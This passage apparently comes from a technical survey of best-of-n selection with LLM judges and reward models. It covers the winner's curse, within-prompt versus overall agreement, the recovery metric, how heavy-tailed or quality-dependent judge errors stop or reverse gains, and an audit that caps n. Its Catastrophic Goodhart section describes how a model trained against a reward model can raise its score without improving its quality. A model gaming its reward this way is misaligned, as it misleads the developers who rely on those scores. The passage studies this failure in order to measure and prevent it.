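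Iyengar repeated part of this work on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the harder programming set CodeContests, and found that false positive rates rise with the ability of the model writing the code. On HumanEval+ they rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found higher false positive rates for weaker models, but they use the term for the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass.

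A strong model's wrong programs can be much harder to catch than a weak model's, yet the programs that pass its tests can still be much more likely to be correct, because it writes fewer wrong programs to begin with. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If 5% of a weak model's programs are correct and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, 22% of its passing programs are wrong. If 90% of a strong model's programs are correct and 31% of its wrong ones pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

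For judges that give scores, part of the difference comes from the threshold an answer must reach to pass. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70B and an 8B model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, which is no better than chance. A developer who upgrades the model that writes the answers therefore has to reset the threshold.

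Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight LLM judges. Replacing one call to a random judge with the majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On GPQA, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single call did, and with 64 candidates it added 4.8 points to the share of questions answered correctly. Iyengar also found that judge accuracy on GPQA varied with the difficulty of the question, so the assumption of one accuracy for all prompts fails in practice.

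Performance can improve even as agreement falls. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model check its own randomly sampled answers, and performance kept improving as they scaled this up, enough to lift Gemini 1.5 Pro above o1-preview on reasoning. In the table of redraws, the share of prompts with a good accepted output rises in every row, while the share of accepted outputs that are good falls. That fall matters to someone who has to rely on each accepted answer rather than count solved problems.

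Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that when answers are simply right or wrong, drawing more candidates never lowers best-of-n accuracy on a fixed prompt, provided a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Where that condition fails, more candidates can lower accuracy. They also prove that results with few samples cannot predict results with many. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small numbers of samples but clearly different accuracy at larger ones. A developer who tests two judges on picking the best of two or three candidates may therefore learn little about which is better at picking the best of fifty.

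### Where the bar sits

When quality is graded, whether an output counts as good depends on where the bar is set, and moving the bar can reverse the effect of selection on agreement. In the earlier normal model, score equals quality plus an independent error, and quality and error each have variance 1. The judge passes an output if its score is above the bar, and the output is good if its quality is above the same bar.

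If the bar for a good output is set at zero, meaning average quality, the judge and the reference agree on 75% of random outputs. When quality is plotted on one axis and error on the other, the points form a round cloud. The judge is wrong only where quality and score have opposite signs, and those regions are two 45-degree wedges that together make up a quarter of the circle.

A typical winner among 16 candidates has a score of 2.50. Its expected quality is half that, 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has a 96% chance of being better than average. Averaged over all winners, the chance is 94%. The score still overstates the winner's quality, but this does no harm because the winner's expected quality is so far above average.

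With the bar at 2, agreement on random outputs rises to 93%, but an output that scores 2.50 has only a 14% chance of being good. The judge passes this output even though its expected quality is far below the bar.

| Bar on both scales | Agreement on random outputs | Agreement at a score of 2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 64% |
| 2 | 93% | 14% |

The two columns move in opposite directions as the bar rises. Most random outputs fall well short of a high bar and the judge correctly fails them, which raises agreement on random outputs. Only 2.3% of outputs have a quality above 2, so with the bar at 2, a judge that failed every output would agree with the reference 98% of the time. But a score of 2.50 becomes weaker evidence that an output clears the bar as the bar rises.

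The 14% is low almost entirely because a pass mark of 2 on a noisy score is used to find outputs with a quality of 2. An output needs a score of 4 to have an even chance of being good. Best-of-n selection contributes little. Among random outputs that pass the mark of 2, only 18% are good. Among best-of-16 winners that pass it, about 22% are good, slightly more because a few winners have very high scores. Across all winners, including those that score below the mark and that the judge correctly fails, agreement is about 42%.

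### Verdicts, scores and close finalists

Selection can therefore raise or lower agreement on verdicts, depending on the base rate and the threshold. Agreement on scores and agreement on which of two candidates is better are separate measures, and a single figure for "agreement with humans" can hide all these differences.

For scores, agreement means that the judge's number is close to the true quality. Selection makes agreement worse on average for raw noisy scores, by the amount the selected scores overstate quality. Properly adjusted scores stay calibrated after selection, but calibration on random outputs is not enough to show that scores are properly adjusted. In the example of easy and hard prompts, a judge that attaches 76% confidence to every output it passes is exactly right on random outputs. After up to sixteen draws, only 56% of accepted outputs are good, so the judge is overconfident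 by 20 points.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such errors can get outside AI. They simulated a scheme for assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could raise employment. The standard method uses one predictive model both to choose assignments and to value them, and it estimated gains of around 60%. They also show that an accurate, well-calibrated model can produce false gains even when a second model, trained on separate data, values the decisions. A model's errors may be small on the decisions people made in the past but large on the unusual ones an optimizer selects.

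A direct check is to measure calibration on winners only. The 2026 paper *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* defines a measure that groups the selected answers, one per problem, by the judge's stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the groups. This check requires reference labels for the winners, which is more work than reusing an existing benchmark of random outputs.

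Comparing two finalists is harder than comparing two random candidates, because finalists have similar scores. In the normal model, if two scores differ by d, the quality difference has mean d/2 and standard deviation 1. Random pairs have an average score gap of 1.60, and the judge prefers the better candidate 75% of the time. The top two of 16 have an average gap of 0.68, and the higher scorer is the better one about 62% of the time. The higher scorer is still the right choice, since its quality is 0.34 higher on average. But a developer who measured 75% on random pairs would overestimate how often the judge picks the better of the two finalists.

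Data from *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, fit this pattern. People compared pairs of submissions and expressed a clear preference in 2,990 of 4,270 cases. The judge gave the preferred submission a higher score in 72.4% of those, and agreement grew with the gap between the two scores. When ties counted as a third possible answer, agreement was only 51% to 53%, depending on how small a gap between the judge's scores counted as a tie.

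## Agreement across prompts and choice within one prompt

A judge's scores can track quality well over a whole dataset and still be of little use for best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Some prompts are easy and get good answers from almost any model, while others get poor answers from all of them. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompts will agree with the reference labels on average, even if it cannot tell which answer to a given prompt is best.

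Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true qualities of 80 and 90, and two answers to a hard prompt have 20 and 30. A judge scores the first pair 90 and 80, and the second pair 30 and 20. It picks the worse answer both times, yet the correlation between its scores and true quality across all four answers is 0.95.

### Splitting the correlation

To separate the two kinds of agreement, write each judge score as the average score for its prompt plus the candidate's deviation from that average, and do the same for the reference labels. The deviations within a prompt sum to zero, so they are uncorrelated with the prompt averages, and the overall correlation is the sum of two terms:

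r_overall = √(B_judge × B_ref) × r_between + √(W_judge × W_ref) × r_within.

B is the share of the variance between prompts, and W = 1 − B is the share within them. The judge's and reference's prompt averages have correlation r_between, and their deviations from those averages have correlation r_within. In the example, B is 0.973 for both judge and reference, r_between is 1 and r_within is −1, so the overall correlation is 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946.

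Only r_within matters for best-of-n.

Researchers who evaluate machine translation already make this distinction. *Ties Matter* (2023) defines one correlation over all translations pooled, and another computed separately for each source text and then averaged. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) tests agreement measures with deliberately limited "sentinel" metrics. One uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. Because it can't be used to choose among translations, a sensible measure of agreement should rank it low.

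### 5,000 prompts with four answers each

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applied the decomposition to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidates. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, identified in the paper as GPT-5, scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100.

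The correlation between scores and reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula, agreement about prompts contributed 0.41 of the 0.47, and agreement about candidates contributed 0.06. With the same variance shares, a judge that ranked the four answers at random would still have reached 0.41, and one with a perfect within-prompt correlation would have reached only 0.63.

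To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg uses recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captures:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks),

where each quality is an average over prompts. Random choice has a recovery of 0% and perfect choice 100%. A judge that does worse than random has negative recovery.

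Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best candidate 31.6% of the time (its top-1 accuracy), compared with about 25% for a random pick. Other figures in the paper imply average scores, on the labels' 0-to-1 scale, of about 0.76 for a random pick, 0.78 for the judge's pick and 0.85 for the best candidate.

In the normal model used earlier, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation for any number of candidates. When score and quality are both measured in standard deviations, a candidate's expected quality is the correlation times its score, and the highest of n scores is on average as large as the highest of n qualities. The judge in the earlier table had a correlation of 0.71 with quality, so it always got about 71% of the perfect judge's improvement. For a correlation of 0.27, the model predicts 27% recovery, but actual recovery was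 6 points lower. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from the model.

Recalibrating the scores does not improve recovery. Across five judges, a rescaling that never reversed the order of two scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 points. A developer could easily mistake the higher correlation for an improvement in the judge.

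### Ties and pairwise judging

The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both candidates the same score in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates tied for the top score, so the system nearly always chose the winner at random from those candidates. Most of the judge's small contribution must therefore have come from ruling out weaker candidates.

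Ties also make an agreement rate easy to misread. Among pairs where neither the judge nor the reference had a tie, they preferred the same candidate 67.6% of the time. Counting the judge's ties as coin flips lowers the figure to 55.2%.

A 20-level scale doesn't have to produce this many ties. In a simulation in the same paper, replacing continuous scores with 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The larger problem is presumably that the judge gives most competent answers the same few scores.

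One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg did this for 7,000 pairs that the judge had already scored separately. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in choosing the better of two rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The most informative cases were the 3,662 pairs in which the separate scores were tied but the labels were not. When the judge compared these answers directly, it made a choice 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one.

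The results were mixed when the judge had to choose among four.

| Test | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, 100 prompts, all pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts, all pairs compared | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

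The second row reuses the comparisons from the first and picks the candidate with the best record. Four candidates form six pairs, but the data contain fewer than two comparisons per prompt on average, and Landesberg treats this result as exploratory. In the last two rows, the judge compared all six pairs, and pairwise judging did worse than separate scores while using more than twice as many tokens. Those samples are small, but someone who adopted pairwise judging because of the first row could use more tokens and make worse choices. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since 16 candidates need 16 separate scores but form 120 pairs.

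### Whose labels these are

The 79.8% in the last row is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main study, where the judge was supposedly the same model. The source of the reference labels makes the discrepancy stranger. Landesberg took stored labels from an earlier project, described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). That paper uses Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sets of responses (the four above and a deliberately bad one). Its reference labels are scores from the same dated version of GPT-5 that the later study names as its judge, and its own judge is the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano.

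If the later study reused those labels, it compared GPT-5's scores with GPT-5's own earlier scores, and a correlation of 0.47 is surprisingly low. GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, reached 0.87 on a sample of the prompts. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1-nano reached 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main result. The main study's scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano, though neither paper says so.

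The decomposition works the same way whichever model produced the scores. But the 21.0% is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 selects answers, and it doesn't measure agreement with people.

### Other judges and other candidates

Landesberg repeated the measurement with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
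|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. As the normal model predicts, recovery was close to the within-prompt correlation, differing by at most about 6 points even for judges with many ties. This prediction fits better than the paper's table of requirements, which lists a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 as enough for 25% recovery. The main judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21.0%.

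The gap between the two correlations depends on how much prompts differ. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, only 30% of the variance in the labels was between problems. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, so the overall figure was less misleading there, but recovery was still only 30%.

All of these measures depend on which candidates are included. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main study, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. The judge was no better at telling the four normal answers apart, but it got credit for avoiding an answer that a random pick would sometimes choose. Reports of recovery, like reports of agreement rates, therefore need to state the population of candidates.

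The four normal answers came from two models and two sets of instructions, whereas best-of-n usually samples one model repeatedly. With different models, a judge can gain something just by recognizing which one tends to write better answers. In a pilot with four samples per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, judged by GPT-4.1-mini and checked against GPT-5.2, the correlation was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, and recovery was 2.2%. The pilot's setup is the closest to ordinary best-of-n, but it had only 24 prompts, so the 2.2% could be far off.

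### Weak scores and overrated winners

Recovery compares the true quality of different picks, not how much their scores overstate it, so low recovery doesn't imply a winner's curse. A judge that gave all four candidates the same score would have a recovery of 0%, but selection wouldn't inflate the winner's score, because no candidate would be picked for scoring higher than the others.

Landesberg does not measure overstatement, but the published figures allow an estimate. The study reports that when one candidate's label is 10 points higher than another's for the same prompt, the judge's score is 1.8 points higher on average, a slope of 0.18. Someone who sees only the scores needs the slope in the other direction, which is the squared within-prompt correlation divided by the first slope:

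0.267² / 0.18 ≈ 0.40.

A candidate that scores 10 points above its prompt's average should therefore have a label only about 4 points above average, and the other 6 points are overstatement. The 0.40 corresponds to k in the earlier shrinkage formula, applied within a prompt. This overstatement is the winner's curse itself, but it is inferred from a straight-line fit over all candidates, and nobody checked the winners directly. It also occurs only when a winner scores above the other candidates, which the many ties often prevent.

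### One sound report among several flawed ones

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a task designed so that the right choice is known. They copied the work of research agents (AI systems that search for sources and write long reports) and had an LLM plant one small flaw in each copy, such as a dropped search condition, a fabricated finding or two swapped citations. Two annotators confirmed that the flaw was in the edited copy and not in the original.

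The judge scored the original and the edited copy separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning flaws, 54.5% of tool-use flaws and 47.5% of flaws in the final report. A judge that guessed and never gave ties would get about 50%. Qwen3-32B got 0.0% on reasoning flaws, almost certainly because it gave most pairs equal scores. Judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole record. GPT-5.4, for example, rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning flaws.

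In the best-of-N version of the test, the judge had to score the original above every one of 4 to 7 flawed copies. Accuracy was lower than on single pairs, and the drop was larger for records of the agent's work than for finished reports. Wang and colleagues call this drop the best-of-N selection gap.

Some gap is inevitable, because a judge that guessed without ties would be right half the time with one flawed copy and a sixth of the time with five. Each extra copy adds another chance for a flawed version to score high by luck, which is how the winner's curse arises. It also adds another chance of a tie, and any tie for the top score counts as a failure. The published results don't separate these effects, so the gap could come entirely from scores too coarse to register a small edit. The test is also harsher than real use, where a system that broke ties at random would sometimes return the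 original.

### A judge that did worse than the first sample

A judge can in principle have negative recovery, and one small experiment appears to show this. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) sampled four answers to each of 30 HotpotQA questions and had a small model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, choose among them. The model chose a correct answer on 3 questions. Taking the first sample would have given 4 correct answers, and taking the most common answer would have given 6.

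The judge lost to the first sample by one question, which could easily be chance. On larger sets, the same judge did slightly better than both the first candidate and the most common answer. It was right on 56.8% of 500 school mathematics problems, compared with 55.4% and 55.8%, and on 15.7% of 300 HotpotQA questions, compared with 15.3% for both. The candidates in these larger tests came from four differently trained versions of a model, so the tests aren't exactly comparable with the smaller one, but the results suggest that the judge provides almost no useful signal. They don't show the winner's curse, because the paper doesn't compare the winning answers' scores with how often those answers were right.

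Zhang, Goel and Ahmad argue that limiting what a weak judge may overrule is better than trying to perfect the judge. Their rule for HotpotQA keeps the most common answer unless it is missing from the supplied documents. In that case, the system uses the judge's choice if it appears in the documents word for word. If neither answer appears, the system can use a newly derived one that does. This got 8 of the 30 questions right and 17.3% of the 300. Part of the gain may come from the new answers, which the unrestricted judge couldn't choose. The rule reached 58.2% on the mathematics problems, but there it returns a newly derived answer whenever one is available and never uses the judge's preference, so restricting the judge can't explain that gain.

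## How the shape of the judge's errors decides what more samples do

In the normal model, the winner's quality keeps rising as the system draws more candidates. Other kinds of error can stop the rise or reverse it. A judge's average accuracy doesn't show which will happen, because best-of-n returns only the candidate the judge ranks highest.

### Where winners come from

Replace each candidate's score with its percentile u, the share of the model's possible answers to that prompt that the judge would score lower. Leaving ties aside, a random candidate's percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is below u only if all n candidates are below u, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

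n × u^(n−1).

The density is flat for n = 1 and concentrates near 1 as n grows. The chance that the winner lies above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 4% with 4 candidates, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256.

The response curve Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at percentile u. As in the normal model, the losers add no information, so the winner's expected quality is the response curve averaged with the density above:

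V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build their analysis on this identity, which they take from Khalaf and colleagues. The response curve doesn't depend on n, so one batch of scored and labelled answers is enough to estimate V(n) for every n up to the batch size.

An extra candidate changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner. After n samples, the chance that the current winner is below percentile u and the next candidate is above it is u^n × (1 − u), which is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The effect of adding a 65th candidate therefore depends mostly on the response curve around percentile 98.5. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) cannot change direction more often than the response curve does. If the curve never falls, more samples never lower expected quality. Khalaf and colleagues studied the case where the curve rises and then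 falls. V(n) then has at most one peak, so a developer can stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps.

### A flaw in the top one percent

Suppose a candidate's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its percentile in the judge's ranking, except that the top 1% of candidates are worthless.

| Candidates (n) | Winners from the top 1% | Mean quality without the flaw | Mean quality with the flaw |
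|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The flaw makes a random candidate worse by only 0.01 on average, so a test on random outputs would probably miss it. But at n = 64, the flaw removes nearly all the benefit of selection.

If two response curves differ only in the top fraction δ of candidates, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n of the range of quality, which is at most nδ. A flaw in the top 0.1% can therefore lower V(n) by at most 1.6% of the range at n = 16, but by up to 63% at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that such a flaw stays essentially invisible until n approaches 1/δ.

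The best n can still be much smaller than 1/δ. In the table, 1/δ is 100, but quality peaks at n = 9 and n = 10. By then, another candidate adds so little quality that a small extra risk of a worthless winner outweighs the gain.

The same bound limits what testing can show. However large a batch a developer tests, some response curve fits the results almost perfectly up to that n and then falls back to the average of random choice. Dorner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about predicting large n from small n.

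### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

Whether the response curve falls at the top depends on how quickly large errors become unlikely. Suppose again that score = quality + error, with the error independent of quality, but let quality have an upper and a lower limit. The simplest case has only good outputs (quality 1) and bad ones (quality 0). A candidate that scores s is either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s. If p is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives

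odds that it is good = (odds before seeing the score) × p(s − 1) / p(s).

The chance that a candidate is good therefore depends on how much less likely the slightly larger error is than the smaller one. The table gives this chance when half of all candidates are good and each error distribution has scale 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
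| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

If the judge's errors are normally distributed, each extra unit of error cuts the probability by a larger factor than the last. A very high score therefore almost certainly comes from a good output, and the winner's quality approaches the maximum as the number of samples, n, grows. The approach is slow. If every output is either good or bad, the share of bad winners shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

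A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and exponential tails. Each extra unit of error is less likely by the same factor, here e ≈ 2.72, however large the error already is. The odds therefore rise from even to 2.72 to 1, or 73%, and stay there. Further samples produce higher scores but not better outputs. A less noisy judge has a higher plateau, and halving the scale of the errors raises it from 73% to 88%.

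If the judge's errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99. An extreme score therefore carries almost no information about quality, and a winner with such a score is little better than a random candidate. Moderately high scores are still informative, so as the number of samples n grows, average quality first rises and then falls back to that of a random choice. Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the outputs are good, the best n is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. These values hold for noise scales of both 1 and 3, although peak quality is lower at 3.

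They also prove that if errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors, the response curve never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. For any other independent error, the curve falls somewhere for some mix of two quality levels. If a judge's errors are normal except for one heavy-tailed error in 10,000, quality must eventually return to the average as n grows, though for small n the difference would be undetectable.

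The overstatement grows without limit in all three columns, because the winner's score keeps rising while its quality is bounded. The winner's curse can therefore occur whether the outputs steadily improve, level off or get worse.

### When the judge is noisiest about bad outputs

These results assume that errors are independent of quality. Suppose errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 1 for good outputs and 2 for bad ones. If half the outputs are good, a candidate that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being good. That chance falls to 45% at a score of 3, 14% at 4, and under 2% at 5.

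Bad outputs come to dominate the highest scores because their scores are more spread out. In the logarithm of the density at score s, the good outputs' higher average contributes a term proportional to s, while the difference in spread contributes a term proportional to s², so the spread always matters more at extreme scores. Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the winner's quality approaches whichever quality level has the largest error variance. If that level is below average, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. If the judge is noisiest about the best outputs, selection works very well.

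Real judges do seem to score wrong answers less consistently. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, had six reward models score 10,000 answers per problem, across 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a model. In about 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

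n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

With standard deviations of 1 and 2, a difference in means of 3 gives about 90 candidates and a difference of 4 gives about 3,000.

The 71% probably exaggerates the danger, because only the upper side of the spread affects which answer best-of-n picks. The scores of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers were skewed towards low values in 10 of the 12 combinations of reward model and dataset. Part of their spread therefore came from answers that the judge rightly scored very low and that best-of-n never picks.

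### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of selection entirely. The paper is mainly about training, where developers often reward a model for scoring well on a reward model and penalize it for drifting from its original behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which is large when the new model often produces outputs that the old one almost never would.

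Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the original model. It only has to produce an output with an extremely high score once in a long while. Under a heavy tail, such outputs are not that rare to begin with, so making them somewhat more common adds little to the KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, the model's average quality ends up no higher than before training, even though the KL penalty was supposed to prevent high scores without better quality.

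They obtain a similar result for rejection sampling with a rising score threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. The result assumes that error and quality are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed, and that quality has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted outputs returns to the average of all outputs. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted outputs grows without limit.

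Laplace errors fall between the cases these two theorems cover. If quality is normal with variance 1 and the errors are Laplace with scale 1, the average quality of passing outputs levels off one standard deviation above the mean. The plateau therefore doesn't require the limits that Gui and colleagues place on quality.

The assumption that the judge's errors are independent of quality is the weak one, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In their counterexample, the judge makes large, normally distributed errors on outputs of middling quality and none on the rest. The errors average zero at every quality level and have light tails, but nearly all the highest scores go to middling outputs, again because their error variance is largest. Raising the score threshold therefore brings the quality of the selected outputs back to the average.

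To see which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B and a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search found strings that Starling overrates, but Llama would almost never write them. The best one scored about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama's probability of writing it was around e^−1340.

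Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Samples of this size are also too small to assess outputs much rarer than one in 10,000. This limit matters a great deal for training, which can make rare outputs common, but much less for best-of-n, which will seldom draw such an output unless n is in the thousands. Other researchers have nevertheless seen quality fall under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

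### Simulated judges and real ones

Gui and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated judges. They combined nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and quality (from 0.5 to 0.95) and three distributions of quality. For each of the 162 combinations, they ran best-of-n up to n = 512 on 20,000 sets of candidates.

When quality was spread evenly over a limited range, neither normal nor Laplace errors made the quality of the chosen output clearly fall as n grew. Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear fall in all 24 combinations. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

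With more accurate judges, quality peaked at a larger n and fell less afterward. At 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. At six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the loss was only 0.02 standard deviations.

In another 12 combinations, the noise depended on output quality. When the noise was greatest for the worst outputs, the winner's quality fell with more samples in four of six combinations, and in the worst of these it dropped below that of a randomly chosen output. One of the four judges ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet its winners lost 0.6 standard deviations of quality after n = 32. A judge can therefore rank outputs well on average and still pick poor winners, at least in a simulation designed to produce that result.

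In a test on real answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question shown and once without it. When the question was shown, none of the eight pairs of reward model and dataset had a clear fall in accuracy as the number of samples, n, grew. Without the question, the only clear fall was for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, where accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6 points.

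| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top 1% compared with the average | Best n | Drop by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Answer with "[Question omitted]" | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Answer with the wrong question | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

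The 6-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 8.8 points, and the other drops could be due to chance. The missing question can't be the whole cause, since the failure nearly vanished when a placeholder replaced the question. In the failing test, the answer also appeared as if the user had written it, instead of as a reply. That seems the more likely cause, and a developer could accidentally make the same mistake when formatting prompts for a judge.

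Gui and colleagues then tested 13 reward models on a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, written by four models from 2024. The collection covers five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and the programming set MBPP+. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the four highest-scored responses were at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+.

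These six judges are poor examples of a hidden flaw among the top-scored outputs. They ranked a correct program above an incorrect one between 39% and 54% of the time, so an ordinary test would have exposed their weakness. Only Eurus-7B showed a clear rise and fall, peaking at n = 2 and losing 5.9 points by n = 32. Four of the others did best at n = 1, so any selection by the judge made the results worse. InternLM2-7B lost the most, at 17.1 points.

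The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. The problem also depended on which model wrote the code. Eurus-7B's top choices were 13.0 points more accurate than average among programs by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate than average among programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

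### An audit of the top scores

Since the top of the response curve decides the outcome, Gui and colleagues propose measuring it directly. Their audit works as follows on the public collection:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, each with the same mix of answering models.
2. On one half, subtract the average accuracy of all 32 responses from that of the four highest-scored ones. They call the result the tail excess.
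3. If the tail excess is negative, find which n from 1 to 32 gives the best accuracy on that half and make it the cap. Otherwise keep n = 32.
4. Measure the gain from the cap on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Testing on separate prompts keeps the winner's curse out of the measured gain.

On the six combinations with a negative tail excess, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 candidates. Averaged over all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points. A rule that generates all 32 candidates and picks one at random, with higher-ranked candidates more likely to be chosen, gained 9.2 points on the six and 0.68 points on all 65. The cap is about as accurate as this rule, but it generates fewer answers and doesn't change the other 59 combinations.

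The audit also predicted well where a cap would help. Nine of the 130 half-datasets showed a clear gain. Given one random half-dataset with a clear gain and one without, the tail excess identifies the one with the gain 98% of the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy on pairs does so 97% of the time, and the difference could be chance. On this collection, a developer who already knew the pairwise accuracy would have learned little more from the audit about which judges to distrust, but would have gained a specific limit on n.

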